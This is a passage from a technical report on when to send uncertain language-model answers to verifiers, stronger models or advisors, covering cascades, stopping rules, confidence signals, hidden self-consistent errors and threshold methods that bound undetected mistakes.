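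Lu and colleagues offer another explanation for reasoning models, suggesting that a separate self-check adds little when the model has already checked its work while solving the problem. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of the Qwen3 models' solutions and 73% of the DeepSeek models', but in 1% to 2% of Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 solutions.

Model family may not explain the whole difference, because the self-check average covers a verifier's own answers while the cross-family average covers other models' answers. A strong model's own answers leave less room for improvement, and its mistakes may be harder to spot, as Iyengar's figures for GPT-4o suggest. An operator can test the effect of family in a particular system by having several verifiers check the same candidate answers from one model.

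Gains were also larger on Sudoku, logic puzzles and maths than on factual and specialist questions. A completed Sudoku grid is much easier to check than to fill in, but checking who discovered an element takes the same knowledge as answering the question. So a model judge is a poor choice for a case that is uncertain because a fact is missing, unless the judge has that fact or can look it up.

Iyengar shows that a majority vote of judges raises the ceiling only if it increases the ratio of the acceptance rate for right answers to the rate for wrong ones. With eight model judges on MATH-500, a single call to a randomly chosen judge accepted 93.1% of right answers and 50.7% of wrong ones. At those rates, an answer with a 20% chance of being right would have only a 31% chance after a judge accepted it. A majority of nine calls accepted 95.5% of right answers and 53.4% of wrong ones, which is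 no better, because a third of the wrong answers were each accepted by at least six of the eight judges. On GPQA, nine calls cut the acceptance of wrong answers by a quarter and added 4.8 points of accuracy when the system drew 64 samples.

### When to stop generating candidates

If the verifier only accepts or rejects, the system can stop at the first accepted answer, because any later accepted answer is equally likely to be right. In Iyengar's tests on CodeContests, this rule matched the success rate of a fixed plan while spending 5% to 25% less.

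With a score, the system must weigh the best candidate so far against the chance of a better one. Kalayci, Raman and Dughmi (2025), in *Optimal Stopping vs Best-Of-N for Inference Time Optimization*, treat this as the Pandora's box problem from economics, in which each box costs money to open and contains an unknown prize. Let $v$ be the score of the next candidate and $c$ the cost of generating it, in the same units. The rule sets a threshold $\tau$ at which the expected improvement just pays for one more candidate:

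$$E\big[\max(v-\tau,\,0)\big]=c .$$

The system stops once a candidate scores at least $\tau$. If scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and each candidate costs 0.02, the left side equals $(1-\tau)^2/2$, so $\tau$ is 0.8. One candidate in five reaches that score, so the system draws five on average. If the cost falls to 0.005, $\tau$ rises to 0.9 and the average rises to ten.

The operator doesn't know how the scores for a new question will be distributed, so Kalayci and colleagues estimate the threshold from the scores seen so far. They deliberately err on the high side so that the system doesn't stop too soon when it has seen only a few scores. They also rescale the scores, because a score that is excellent for one prompt can be ordinary for another. On two sets of chat prompts, their method matched the average score of best-of-n with 15% to 35% fewer candidates.

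That saves computation, but the rule relies on the verifier's score, so it also stops at wrong answers if the verifier scores them too highly. An operator who cares about wrong answers also has to account for the harm they do, as in Stroebl and colleagues' experiment, and this requires knowing $p$ and $f$ for the cases at hand.

Iyengar suggests estimating these from a small pilot with known answers, typically 8 to 64 samples per task. In tests on unseen tasks, the best version of this method came within 0.8 points of the best choice in hindsight, while every fixed rule, such as always using the strongest model, lost at least 2.5 points in at least one case. Averages over mixed tasks can mislead. When Iyengar used the judges' average acceptance rates for all GPQA questions, the predicted gain from nine calls at 64 samples was 10 points, but the actual gain was 4.8. Using each pilot question's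 own rates lowered the prediction to 4.6. An operator who sends only flagged cases to a verifier should therefore run the pilot on flagged cases.

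## When does passing the case to a stronger model help?

A verifier can't return a correct answer that the first model never produced. If all twenty candidates are wrong, the case needs a different solver, usually a bigger, more expensive model.

### How a cascade differs from a router

In a two-model cascade, the cheap model answers every case. When the confidence signal is below the threshold, the system also calls the expensive model and uses its answer instead. If the models cost $c_1$ and $c_2$ per call and the system escalates a share $r$ of cases, the average cost per case is $c_1+r\,c_2$. With calls at 1 cent and 12 cents and 30% of cases escalated, the average is 4.6 cents, compared with 12 cents for always calling the expensive model.

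A router picks one model based on the question alone, so it never gets two answers to the same case. But it has less evidence, because it can't use the cheaper model's uncertainty about a particular date or sum.

Chen, Zaharia and Zou's *FrugalGPT* (2023) made cascades of language models popular, according to Pishehvar, Morandi and Viswanathan's *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* (2026). *FrugalGPT* calls commercial models from cheapest to most expensive and stops when a learned score for the answer is high enough. It reported large savings at the same quality. In the same year, Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues asked in *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* whether the first model's confidence is enough to decide when to escalate. It may not be, since it describes only the first of the two models.

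### Where a second model changes the result

Escalation changes accuracy only when exactly one of the two models is right. It gains a right answer if the first model is wrong and the second right, and loses one in the reverse case. Pishehvar and colleagues describe the typical pattern by difficulty:

| Difficulty | Cheap model | Expensive model | Effect of escalating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Right | Right | Extra cost, no gain |
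| Medium | Wrong | Right | Corrects the answer |
| High | Wrong | Wrong | Extra cost, no gain |

*Knowing When to Ask for Help* reports a test of two Qwen2.5-Coder models, with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, on 257 short programming tasks. The small model solved 62.3% of them and the large one 80.9%. The published counts imply that both solved 154 tasks, only the large model solved 54, only the small one solved 6, and neither solved 43.

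The large model could correct 54 of the small model's 97 failures. The other 43 would stay wrong, and they would go unflagged unless the operator also checks the large model's answers. Even an operator who escalated exactly the right cases would reach 83.3% accuracy, only 2.4 points better than calling the large model every time, so the cascade's main advantage on these tasks is that it costs less.

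Pishehvar and colleagues recommend measuring this margin before building a cascade. It equals the share of cases where the small model is right and the large one is wrong, because a perfect cascade would keep the small model's answer in those cases. If the margin is close to zero, no confidence signal can make the cascade much more accurate than the large model alone.

### What the confidence signal has to predict

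Let $p_1(s)$ and $p_2(s)$ be the chances that the first and second model are right when the first model's confidence signal is $s$. Escalating such a case raises accuracy by $p_2(s)-p_1(s)$ on average. Bouchard (2026), in *Is Escalation Worth It?*, shows that at the best threshold $\tau$ for a given budget,

$$p_2(\tau)-p_1(\tau)=\lambda\,c_2 ,$$

where $\lambda$ is the accuracy that one more unit of money buys. In a longer cascade, the ratio of accuracy gained to money spent should be the same at every threshold. Otherwise the operator could gain accuracy for free by escalating less at one step and more at another.

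A single threshold works well if the benefit of escalating shrinks steadily as confidence rises. This may not hold for the least confident cases. Suppose that on the 10% of cases with the lowest confidence, the cheap model is right 20% of the time and the expensive one 25%. On the next 20% of cases, they are right 50% and 85% of the time. It would be better to escalate the second group, where accuracy rises by 35 points, and skip the first, where it rises by 5. A single threshold can't do that, because it always escalates the least confident cases first.

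Bouchard also derives an identity that measures how much the confidence signal contributes. Imagine escalating a share $t$ of cases, starting with the least confident, and compare the accuracy with that of escalating the same share at random. Random escalation moves accuracy in a straight line from the first model's accuracy $a_1$ to the second's, $a_2$. Averaged over every share $t$ from 0 to 1, the gain over random escalation is

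$$G=a_1(1-a_1)\left(A_1-\tfrac12\right)-a_2(1-a_2)\left(A_2-\tfrac12\right).$$

Here $A_1$ is the AUROC of the first model's confidence signal for predicting whether that model's answers are right. $A_2$ is the same signal's AUROC for predicting whether the second model's answers are right.

The proof starts by ranking the cases by confidence and giving each a position $\rho$ between 0 (least confident) and 1. The system escalates a case at position $\rho$ whenever $t$ is above $\rho$, which happens for a share $1-\rho$ of the possible values of $t$. Averaged over $t$, random escalation would send the same case on half the time, so ranking changes its chance of escalation by $\tfrac12-\rho$. Multiplying this by the change in correctness from escalating and averaging over cases gives the covariance between $\rho$ and the first model's correctness, minus the covariance between $\rho$ and the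 second model's correctness. Each covariance equals $a(1-a)(A-\tfrac12)$ for the model in question.

For example, the first model might have 70% accuracy, the second 85%, and the signal $A_1=0.8$. If the signal is unrelated to the second model's success, $A_2$ is 0.5, the second term is zero, and the average gain is $0.7\times0.3\times0.3=6.3$ points. If the signal also predicts the second model's success with an AUROC of 0.7, the gain falls by $0.85\times0.15\times0.2$, or about 2.6 points, to about 3.8. The signal finds the first model's mistakes just as well, but the second model now repeats more of them.

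$A_2$ should be high when low confidence mostly marks cases that are hard for both models. Papers usually report $A_1$ as the AUROC for a confidence signal, but $A_1$ alone isn't enough to determine whether escalation will help.

### What Bouchard measured

Bouchard built cascades from eight models, ranging from Llama 3.1-8B to GPT-4o, and used prices from May 2026. The five benchmarks were MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions), TriviaQA and SimpleQA (short factual questions), MATH (competition problems) and LiveCodeBench (programming). The study compared nine confidence signals, none of which required a second call to the model. Five came directly from token probabilities, and the other four were small trained predictors.

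Two-model cascades beat the best single model within the same budget by 2.1 to 8.2 points on average, depending on the benchmark and signal. For each of 500 budgets, the models and thresholds came from an exhaustive search on half the questions, and the other half served as the test set. This procedure ran on 50 random splits.

The table shows the results for one signal, the average gap in probability between the most likely token and the second most likely. The last two columns are in percentage points.

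| Benchmark | AUROC for first model ($A_1$) | AUROC for second model ($A_2$) | Gain over random escalation | Gain over best affordable single model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 0.792 | 0.681 | 2.2 | 3.9 |
| TriviaQA | 0.704 | 0.617 | 2.3 | 5.3 |
| MATH | 0.635 | 0.626 | 0.3 | 2.8 |
| SimpleQA | 0.676 | 0.562 | 1.1 | 8.2 |
| LiveCodeBench | 0.758 | 0.666 | 1.9 | 7.1 |

On MATH, the confidence signal predicted the second model's success almost as well as the first's, so it was barely better than chance at choosing which cases to escalate. The cascade still beat the best single model within budget by 2.8 points. The gains over chance and over a single model are averaged differently, one over escalation rates and the other over budgets, so one can't be subtracted from the other. But the comparison suggests that much of the gain over a single model does not come from the confidence signal.

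The gain probably comes from being able to spend the whole budget. Suppose two models cost 1 cent and 10 cents per call, have accuracies of 70% and 85%, and the budget is 5 cents per case. An operator limited to one model must use the cheap one and leave 4 cents unspent. A cascade can spend those 4 cents by sending 40% of cases to the stronger model, which would raise accuracy to 76% even if it picked those cases at random. So the gain of 2.1 to 8.2 points fairly measures what a cascade offers someone on a fixed budget, but it overstates how well the system identifies the cases that need the stronger model.

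Allowing cascades of more than two models added almost nothing to accuracy. Bouchard compared limits of three, four and five models with a limit of two, for every signal and benchmark. In 118 of 135 comparisons, the higher limit did not improve average test accuracy, and the largest improvement was 0.43 points. The longer cascades did better on the questions used to choose them, which suggests overfitting, but that isn't the whole explanation. Even when cascades were chosen and tested on the same questions, a third model added at most 0.9 points at any budget.

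Bouchard tested what would make a third model worthwhile by replacing the real signals, which had an AUROC of 0.63 to 0.80 for the first model's answers, with simulated ones at 0.9. When the simulated signals depended only on whether the current model was right, a third model added 0.44 to 1.07 points on four of the five benchmarks. Bouchard then made the signals also depend on each question's difficulty, measured by how many of the other seven models got it wrong, while keeping the AUROC at 0.9. When difficulty influenced the signals as much as that AUROC allowed, the gains on those four benchmarks became small losses. A better error detector for the first model would therefore not be enough to justify a longer cascade, because the detector must also distinguish that model's own mistakes from questions that every model gets wrong.

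One way to get such a signal is to train a predictor to estimate the difference in correctness between the next model and the current one, a target that Bouchard takes from Jitkrittum and colleagues. Two of the trained predictors did this, while the other two used the same inputs to estimate whether the current model was right. When the input was a numerical summary of the question and answer text, predicting the difference raised the cascade's gain over a single model from 5.3 to 7.2 points on TriviaQA and from 4.7 to 7.3 on LiveCodeBench, but made no difference on MMLU. The predictors also used slightly different statistical methods, but the improvements are large enough to suggest that the target matters. On MMLU and SimpleQA, an untrained signal based on token probabilities still did best.

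All of this comes from one pool of models, most of them well behind the best of 2026. The mistakes of models in a newer pool could overlap differently, and an operator can measure the overlap with a few hundred test questions.

### Does the signal add anything to the question's difficulty?

A signal can also look useful because it tracks how hard a question appears, which software may be able to tell without calling a model. Pishehvar and colleagues added a control for this after it overturned one of their results.

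The study paired a small and a large model from Google's Gemma 3 family. The small model answered each question ten times, and a separate language model grouped the answers by meaning. The uncertainty signal was the entropy of the answers across these groups. This is a version of semantic entropy and is similar to the agreement between samples used in self-consistency.

On computer-generated arithmetic problems, the signal detected the small model's errors with an AUROC of 0.830 in one run and 0.867 in another. Multiplying the number of digits by the number of operations, which a few lines of code can extract from the question, gave 0.839 and 0.830, so the ten samples added nothing measurable. The two runs used the same questions and models, so the difference of 0.037 between the signal's scores came from random sampling alone. Pishehvar and colleagues treat any difference below 0.04 as noise.

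On 250 GSM8K problems, with models of 1 and 12 billion parameters, the signal passed the same control. Its AUROC for the small model's errors was 0.871, compared with 0.649 for difficulty. The difficulty measure had an advantage because it counted the calculation steps in the reference solution, which a deployed system would not have. On a second sample of 150 problems, the signal's AUROC was 0.863.

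An operator mainly wants to know whether the large model would correct the answer, and the signal's AUROC for that was lower, at 0.734. Both models failed on 43% of the problems, and the small model's samples scatter on those problems just as they do on the ones the large model can solve. Still, choosing cases by disagreement was clearly better than choosing them at random:

| Share of cases escalated | Accuracy, most disagreement first | Accuracy, random choice |
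|---|---|---|
| 0% | 37.2% | 37.2% |
| 17% | 42.4% | 39.1% |
| 37% | 50.0% | 41.3% |
| 56% | 52.8% | 43.5% |
| 89% | 49.6% | 47.3% |
| 100% | 48.4% | 48.4% |

The largest gain over random escalation was 9.3 points, when the cascade escalated 56% of the problems. At that rate the cascade also beat the large model alone by 4.4 points, because it kept some of the small model's right answers on problems the large model would have gotten wrong. The small model was right and the large one wrong on 8.8% of the problems.

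That last figure may be inflated. The small model's answer was a vote over ten samples, while the large model answered once. Both models were also limited to 256 tokens per answer, and the large model's 48.4% is low for GSM8K. In Ghosal and colleagues' tests, a model with 1.5 billion parameters scored 82.2%, using 385 tokens in normal operation. If the limit cut off some answers, it could explain some of the large model's errors. It could also have made the signal look better, since answers cut off mid-calculation are likely to disagree. The claim that a cascade can beat its own stronger model needs a test in which both models get the same number of samples and enough tokens to finish.

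A third benchmark, PopQA, asks about little-known people and things. In a small pilot, the large model answered 28% of questions correctly and the small one 12%, and the small model got none right that the large one missed. No cascade could therefore be more accurate than the large model alone, and Pishehvar and colleagues dropped the benchmark. They call escalation the wrong remedy here because both models lack the facts and need to look them up. That is true of the 72% of questions that both models got wrong. But escalation more than doubled the number of right answers, so a cascade could still have matched the large model's accuracy at a lower cost.

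### When the signal costs more than the stronger model

Drawing ten samples to decide whether to escalate is expensive, because the system does it for every case. Let $k$ be the number of samples and let one answer from the large model cost $\gamma$ times as much as one from the small model. A cascade that escalates a share $r$ of cases then costs $k+r\gamma$ per case, while always calling the large model costs $\gamma$. The cascade is cheaper only if

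$$\gamma>\frac{k}{1-r}.$$

With ten small-model samples per case and 30% escalation, a cascade saves money only if the large model costs more than 14.3 times as much as the small one. Pishehvar and colleagues used parameter counts as a rough guide to price, which made the large model in their GSM8K test about 12 times as expensive as the small one. Their most accurate cascade escalated 56% of cases and cost 16.7 times the price of one small-model call per case, or 39% more than calling the large model every time.

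Using five samples instead of ten solved the problem without lowering the AUROC for the small model's errors, which was 0.865 rather than 0.862. With three samples, it fell to 0.791. A cascade that used five samples and also considered token probabilities was cheaper and more accurate than the large model alone, at a cost of 9.8 units and an accuracy of 50.8%. Real prices also depend on hardware and on how many requests a server handles at once, so an operator should use measured costs in the formula.

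A signal from the token probabilities of a single answer needs no extra samples, so $k=1$. If 30% of cases are then escalated, this costs less than always using the large model as long as the large model costs more than about 1.4 times as much as the small one. For this reason, Bouchard left out signals that require extra calls.

Pishehvar and colleagues also tried looking up similar past questions for which they already knew both models' results. This needs no samples from the small model and brought the cost down to 6.8 units per case. On GSM8K, it detected the small model's errors with an AUROC of only 0.607. Its AUROC for predicting the large model's success fell from 0.908 on the arithmetic problems to 0.518 on GSM8K, close to chance. They had predicted this drop, because similar-looking arithmetic problems are almost always equally hard, so a lookup works well, whereas two GSM8K stories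 with similar wording can require very different numbers of steps.

### Asking for help during a task

The cascades above wait for a complete answer. A coding agent may work for an hour and run hundreds of commands before it has one, so it makes sense to bring in the stronger model earlier.

Anthropic's *The advisor strategy* (2026), published in April, introduced a tool for this. A cheaper Claude model, Sonnet or the smaller Haiku, carries out the task and can ask the more capable Opus for advice. Anthropic's *Advisor tool*, the developer documentation, explains how a call works:

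1. The working model calls the advisor without writing a question.
2. Anthropic's server sends the advisor the entire transcript, including the instructions, earlier steps and tool results.
3. The advisor replies with a plan, a correction or a recommendation to stop, usually in 400 to 700 tokens.
4. The working model reads the advice and continues.

The advisor can't run commands or search, so it can't check anything outside the transcript. It costs little because it writes only a short plan, while the working model writes all the code. The operator can limit the number of calls per request. If a call fails, for instance because the advisor is overloaded, the working model receives an error and continues without advice. An operator who relies on the advisor for difficult decisions should log these failures. Opus 5 returns its advice to the operator only in encrypted form, while Opus 4.8 returns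 readable text.

In Anthropic's own tests, Sonnet 4.6 with an Opus 4.6 advisor scored 2.7 points higher than Sonnet alone on SWE-bench Multilingual, a set of software bugs in several programming languages, and cost 11.9% less per task. The scores are averages over five attempts at 300 problems. However, according to a footnote, Sonnet alone used adaptive thinking, while Sonnet with the advisor had thinking turned off and was given special instructions for coding. Some of the saving may come from turning off thinking, and some of the improvement from the instructions.

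A test on BrowseComp, which requires long web searches, is a cleaner comparison because thinking was off in every run and Haiku did not get the special instructions. Haiku scored 19.7% alone and 41.2% with an Opus advisor. With the advisor, it scored 29% below Sonnet but cost 85% less per task. These are also the company's own figures, from one attempt at each of 1,266 problems.

The working model decides when to call the advisor, and it doesn't always choose well. Anthropic found that a reminder to call the advisor raised Haiku's success rate by about 7 points on tasks where it had not yet done so. The same reminder had no measurable effect on Sonnet and slightly lowered Opus's success rate. On tasks where the first call normally came at the seventh turn or later, a reminder at the second turn coincided with a drop of 3 to 4 points, perhaps because the advisor had little to read that early.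 Anthropic considers the tool a poor fit for single questions, which leave nothing to plan, and for work that needs the stronger model at every step. The benefit also shrinks as the working model approaches the advisor's ability.

*Knowing When to Ask for Help*, published in August 2026, uses separate software, rather than the small model itself, to decide when to pass a case to a stronger model. While the small model writes, the software estimates the chance $B_t$ that the finished answer will be right, and hands the case over when that chance falls too low. At each token, it observes a signal such as the entropy of the model's next-token probabilities. It then multiplies the current odds of success by a likelihood ratio, which is how often that signal occurs in right answers divided by how often it occurs in wrong ones. If the odds start at 60 to 40 and the signal is twice as common in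 wrong answers, the chance of success falls from 60% to 43%.

If the only alternative to escalating now is to finish the answer, the software should escalate at token $t$ when

$$B_t<q-\frac{\gamma}{L}+\frac{(T-t)\,\kappa}{L}.$$

In this formula, $q$ is the stronger model's chance of being right, $\gamma$ is the cost of escalating, $L$ is the loss from a wrong answer, $\kappa$ is the cost of one more token, and $T$ is the length of the full answer. If the stronger model is always right ($q=1$), the threshold at the last token is $1-\gamma/L$, the same as DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju's threshold for sending a case to a person.

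This simple rule escalates too soon. In a simulation with 40 tokens, $q=0.9$, $\gamma=0.15$, $L=1$ and $\kappa=0.002$, the threshold at the first token was 0.83. The small model's usual success rate was 60%, so the software handed over 62% of cases after a single token. The rule doesn't account for the fact that generating another token takes little compute and may settle the doubt. A rule that does kept the threshold below 0.1 until the last token, then raised it to 0.75. It reached 96.0% accuracy instead of 93.4%, at a lower cost.

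The test on 257 programming tasks used a simpler version with a fixed threshold of 0.5. The software handed 37% of tasks to the stronger model, on average 29% of the way through the small model's answer, and accuracy rose from 62.3% to 74.7%. The two models together wrote 2% fewer tokens than the small model would have alone. Letting the small model finish every answer before deciding whether to hand over the task took 41% more tokens than the small model alone, for about the same accuracy.

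The token count understates the compute that early escalation uses, because it treats a token from the 7-billion-parameter model like one from the 1.5-billion-parameter model. The large model also started each task from the beginning, so the test measures the saving from abandoning a failing answer, not the value of handing over partial work. Deciding early also means relying on weaker evidence, since the estimate's AUROC was 0.51 at the start of an answer, which is close to chance, and rose to 0.76 by the end.

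Wrong answers given with confidence remain a problem for any rule of this kind. In another simulation, *Knowing When to Ask for Help* gave some failing answers the same signals as successful ones. When 30% of the failures looked like successes, accuracy fell from 95.2% to 85.7%, and the software escalated 37% of cases instead of 47%.

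## How can an operator tell a corrected error from a hidden one?

Sending an uncertain case to more compute or a stronger model always produces an answer, and a corrected answer looks no different from a repeated error. An operator who knows the right answers for a sample of cases can tell them apart, but has to count both how many answers are wrong and how many of those go out without a warning.

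### A ledger for 1,000 cases

Suppose the first model answers 1,000 cases and gets 140 wrong. The confidence signal flags 200 cases, including 100 of the wrong ones, so the 800 accepted answers contain the other 40. A stronger model then answers the flagged cases. It corrects 60 of the 100 wrong answers and replaces 10 of the 100 right ones with wrong ones, which leaves 50 wrong answers among the 200.

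Total errors fall from 140 to 90, and accuracy rises from 86% to 91%. The number of unmarked errors depends on which answers the operator releases:

| What the operator releases | Cases released | Unmarked errors | Share of released answers that are wrong | Cases held back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the accepted answers | 800 | 40 | 5.0% | 200 |
| Everything, after escalation | 1,000 | 90 | 9.0% | 0 |
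| Everything except the cases that the stronger model flags | 960 | 65 | 6.8% | 40 |

In the last row, the operator also computes a confidence signal for the stronger model. It flags 40 of that model's 200 answers, and 25 of the 40 are wrong. The stronger model gives the same answers in the last two rows, so accuracy is 91% in both, but the policy in the last row releases 25 fewer wrong answers. Accuracy alone doesn't show this difference. The report should also include the number of cases held back, because a system can avoid unmarked errors by releasing nothing.

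Suppose a right answer is worth $b$, a wrong one does harm $h$, and a case held back counts as zero. Releasing all 200 flagged cases is then worth $150b-50h$, and releasing only the 160 that pass the second flag is worth $135b-25h$. Releasing all 200 is best only if $h$ is below $0.6b$. Releasing only the 160 is best if $h$ is between $0.6b$ and $5.4b$, and if $h$ is higher, the operator should hold back all 200.

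The 40 wrong answers that the first model gave with confidence appear in every row, because the system never escalates them.

### Errors that never get flagged

Some of these are mistakes that the model makes every time. Under Tan and colleagues' strict definition, an error is self-consistent if the model's most likely answer is wrong and 15 further samples all mean the same thing as that answer. They called all other errors inconsistent.

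In tests of nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, on trivia questions (TriviaQA) and science questions (SciQ), inconsistent errors became much rarer as the models grew, while self-consistent errors stayed about as common or became slightly more so. A larger model therefore makes fewer mistakes, but a larger share of them can't be detected by comparing its samples. If a small model makes 30 inconsistent errors and 10 self-consistent ones, and a large model makes 10 of each, the self-consistent share doubles from a quarter to a half.

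Some of these errors may be less entrenched than the name suggests. Tan and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 0.5, which makes likely words even likelier. If one word decides between two answers and the model's odds are 4 to 1, this setting raises them to 16 to 1. At a higher temperature, some of the 15 samples would probably have disagreed.

Tan and colleagues then tested how well various signals separate right answers from each kind of error. The ranges cover both question sets and four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters.

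| Signal | AUROC, inconsistent errors | AUROC, self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | 0.65–0.86 | 0.46–0.63 |
| The model's own judgement of whether its answer is true | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |
| Disagreement among samples | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| Classifier on the model's internal states | 0.86–0.96 | 0.75–0.86 |
| The same, plus a second model's internal states | 0.89–0.98 | 0.81–0.93 |

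Disagreement among samples almost by definition fails to detect self-consistent errors, because the samples agree on the same wrong answer. Samples sometimes disagree even when the model is right, so this measure often makes a self-consistent error look safer than a correct answer. Pishehvar and colleagues suggest that token probabilities could in principle expose a model that is consistently wrong, but the probabilities did little better than chance on these errors.

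The method in the last row runs a second model on the question and the first model's answer. A small classifier, trained on answers already marked right or wrong, turns the second model's internal activity into an error score. The method then averages this score with the one from the first model's internal states. On self-consistent errors, adding the second model raised the AUROC by about 0.06 on average, and by about 0.08 when the classifiers had been trained on the other question set.

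A second model helps because models often don't share self-consistent errors. Llama 3.1-70B consistently made the same mistake on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error. The 60% match rate in the leaderboard study of correlated errors is far higher, but it counts only questions that both models got wrong.

A small model can serve as the reader. For answers from Qwen2.5-7B on SciQ, a 3-billion-parameter Llama reader raised the AUROC from 0.825 to 0.845, and a 70-billion-parameter one raised it to 0.879. When Qwen2.5-72B was the reader, the best weighting gave no weight to the first model's internal states. An operator who can't see those states because the main model is a closed commercial product could therefore use an open model as the reader.

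In the ledger, a signal with an AUROC of about 0.87 might catch 70% of the 40 accepted errors while also flagging 15% of the 760 right answers. That would send another 142 cases, 28 of them wrong, to the stronger model. Whether this is worthwhile depends on the price of a call and how many of the 28 errors the stronger model can correct.

### Checking the cases a system has cleared

To estimate how many errors remain, the operator needs to label a random sample of the cases the system released without a flag. If the true error rate is $R$, the chance of finding no errors among $n$ cases is $(1-R)^n$, which is 4.9% for a 1% error rate and 300 cases. A sample of 300 with no errors therefore shows, with 95% confidence, that the error rate is below about 1%. One error in the sample raises that upper limit to 1.6%, and three raise it to 2.6%. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes a sample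 of about 3,000 cases with no errors.

Cases that the first model cleared and cases that the stronger model cleared need separate samples. In the last row of the ledger, 5% of the 800 answers accepted from the first model are wrong, compared with 16% of the 160 that the stronger model answered and cleared. A random sample of 300 from all 960 would include only about 50 of the escalated cases, and the overall error rate of 6.8% would hide the higher rate among them.

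Human labels are expensive, so an operator may want a model judge to mark most of the answers. Its raw verdicts give the wrong error rate, but a labelled sample can correct them. Let the judge accept a share $s$ of right answers and a share $f$ of wrong ones. If it accepts a share $A$ of all answers, the share that is really right is

$$\pi=\frac{A-f}{s-f}.$$

A judge that accepts 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones would accept 84.6% of the answers in the ledger, and the formula recovers the true share of right answers, 91%. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) examines such corrections when the labelled sample has a different mix of right and wrong answers from the live cases. The formula still works if $s$ and $f$ stay the same. A correction based on the share of accepted answers that were right in the labelled sample fails, because that share depends on the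 mix. For this judge, the share is 75% if half of all answers are right and 97% if 91% are.

Even $s$ and $f$ can change when a stronger model writes the answers. Similarly, the programming tests in Iyengar's analysis passed a larger share of a strong model's wrong programs than of a weak model's. The operator should therefore measure the judge's error rates on answers from the model that receives the escalated cases.

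Operators also need to check calibration at each step of a cascade. *Do Small Language Models Know When They're Wrong?* (2026) checked the first step, using small models that grade educational assessments. Claude Haiku's stated confidence tracked its accuracy closely, and a cascade of Claude models matched the larger model's scoring quality at 76% lower cost. Gemini Lite stated almost full confidence in every decision, so operators couldn't use its confidence to choose which cases to escalate.

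A signal that worked well on ordinary cases can be misleading after escalation. In the ledger, the stronger model's signal clears 90% of its right answers (135 of 150) and half of its wrong ones (25 of 50). If the operator had tested the signal on an ordinary mix of cases, where the stronger model is right 92% of the time, the same rates would have made 95% of the cleared answers right. On the escalated cases, only 84% of the cleared answers are right because, as with a verifier, harder cases contain more wrong answers to let through. The operator should therefore set the second threshold using cases that the first model has passed on.

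A comparison with random escalation at equal cost shows whether the first signal is useful. A random 200 of the 1,000 cases would contain about 28 wrong answers, so even a perfect stronger model could correct only about 28, whereas flagging produced a net gain of 50. But if the signal requires four extra samples for every case, and a call to the stronger model costs as much as 20 samples, the money spent on the signal would pay for another 200 calls. A random 400 cases would contain about 56 wrong answers, so random escalation could then produce the larger gain. Pishehvar and colleagues averaged 20 random selections for this comparison and also checked whether the signal did better than the question's apparent difficulty.

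### Setting thresholds that limit hidden errors

An audit finds hidden errors after the system has released them. *Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) presents a method that limits the share of such errors in advance. The method applies to models that judge which of two texts people would prefer, such as two summaries of the same post. An error here is a verdict that differs from the human preference.

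1. Simulate several annotators. The operator runs the judge up to five times on each pair. Each prompt contains a few examples of a different person's past choices, or of majority choices if individual ones are not available.
2. Measure confidence. Software averages the probabilities from these runs. If they favour summary A with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.9, 0.4 and 0.5, the verdict is A with a confidence of 0.7.
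3. Set a threshold. On 500 human-labelled pairs, software tries the strictest threshold first and then progressively looser ones. For each, it computes an upper limit on the error rate among accepted pairs, and stops when the limit exceeds the target.
4. Escalate. A cheap judge goes first and passes on the pairs below its threshold. Each later judge has its own threshold, which software sets using only the labelled pairs that the earlier judges passed on.
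5. Abstain. If the last judge isn't confident enough either, the system gives no verdict.

For the upper limit in step 3, suppose a threshold accepts $n$ labelled pairs and the judge disagrees with people on $k$ of them. The limit is the largest error rate $R$ that still satisfies

$$P\big(\mathrm{Bin}(n,R)\le k\big)\ge\delta ,$$

where $\mathrm{Bin}(n,R)$ is the number of errors in $n$ independent cases and $\delta$ is the accepted risk that the guarantee fails. With a 10% target, $\delta=10\%$ and 100 accepted pairs, the judge may disagree on at most 5 pairs. In a cascade of three judges, each gets only a third of $\delta$, which lowers the maximum to 4.

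The cascade's error rate is a weighted average of its judges' error rates, so it can't exceed the highest of them. If each judge's error limit fails with probability at most $\delta/3$, the chance that any of the three fails is at most $\delta$. So with probability at least 90% over the choice of labelled pairs, at least 90% of the verdicts on new pairs will agree with people.

Jung and colleagues tested this with a cascade of Mistral-7B, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on Reddit post summaries (TL;DR) and chatbot responses (ChatArena). They randomly split the data 1,000 times and counted how often the verdicts met the target.

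| Method | Summaries judged | Runs meeting the 90% target | Chat pairs judged | Runs meeting the 85% target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 judges every pair | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| GPT-4, confidence taken at face value | 89.6% | 42.0% | 95.2% | 0.1% |
| GPT-4, loosest threshold that met the target on labelled pairs | 57.7% | 47.5% | 60.9% | 54.4% |
| Full cascade | 55.7% | 90.8% | 63.2% | 91.0% |

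The third row shows why the method needs an upper limit. A threshold that barely meets the target on the labelled pairs will miss it on new ones about half the time. The full cascade leaves a margin for an unlucky sample and still judges almost as many pairs.

Out of 1,000 pairs of summaries, the cascade would judge about 557 and flag the other 443. Up to 56 of its verdicts would be hidden disagreements. At a target of 80%, replacing GPT-4 with the weaker Mixtral model lowered the share of chat pairs judged from 77.6% to 68.3%, but the share of runs meeting the target stayed at about 91%. The weaker judges left more pairs undecided without hiding more disagreements.

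Simulating annotators made GPT-4's confidence more informative on AlpacaEval, a set of chat instructions, raising its AUROC from 0.642 for token probabilities to 0.723. When random choices replaced the human ones in the prompts' examples, the AUROC was still 0.705, so most of the gain came from varying the prompt. On the summaries, human choices gave a small gain and random ones gave almost none.

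### What the guarantee leaves out

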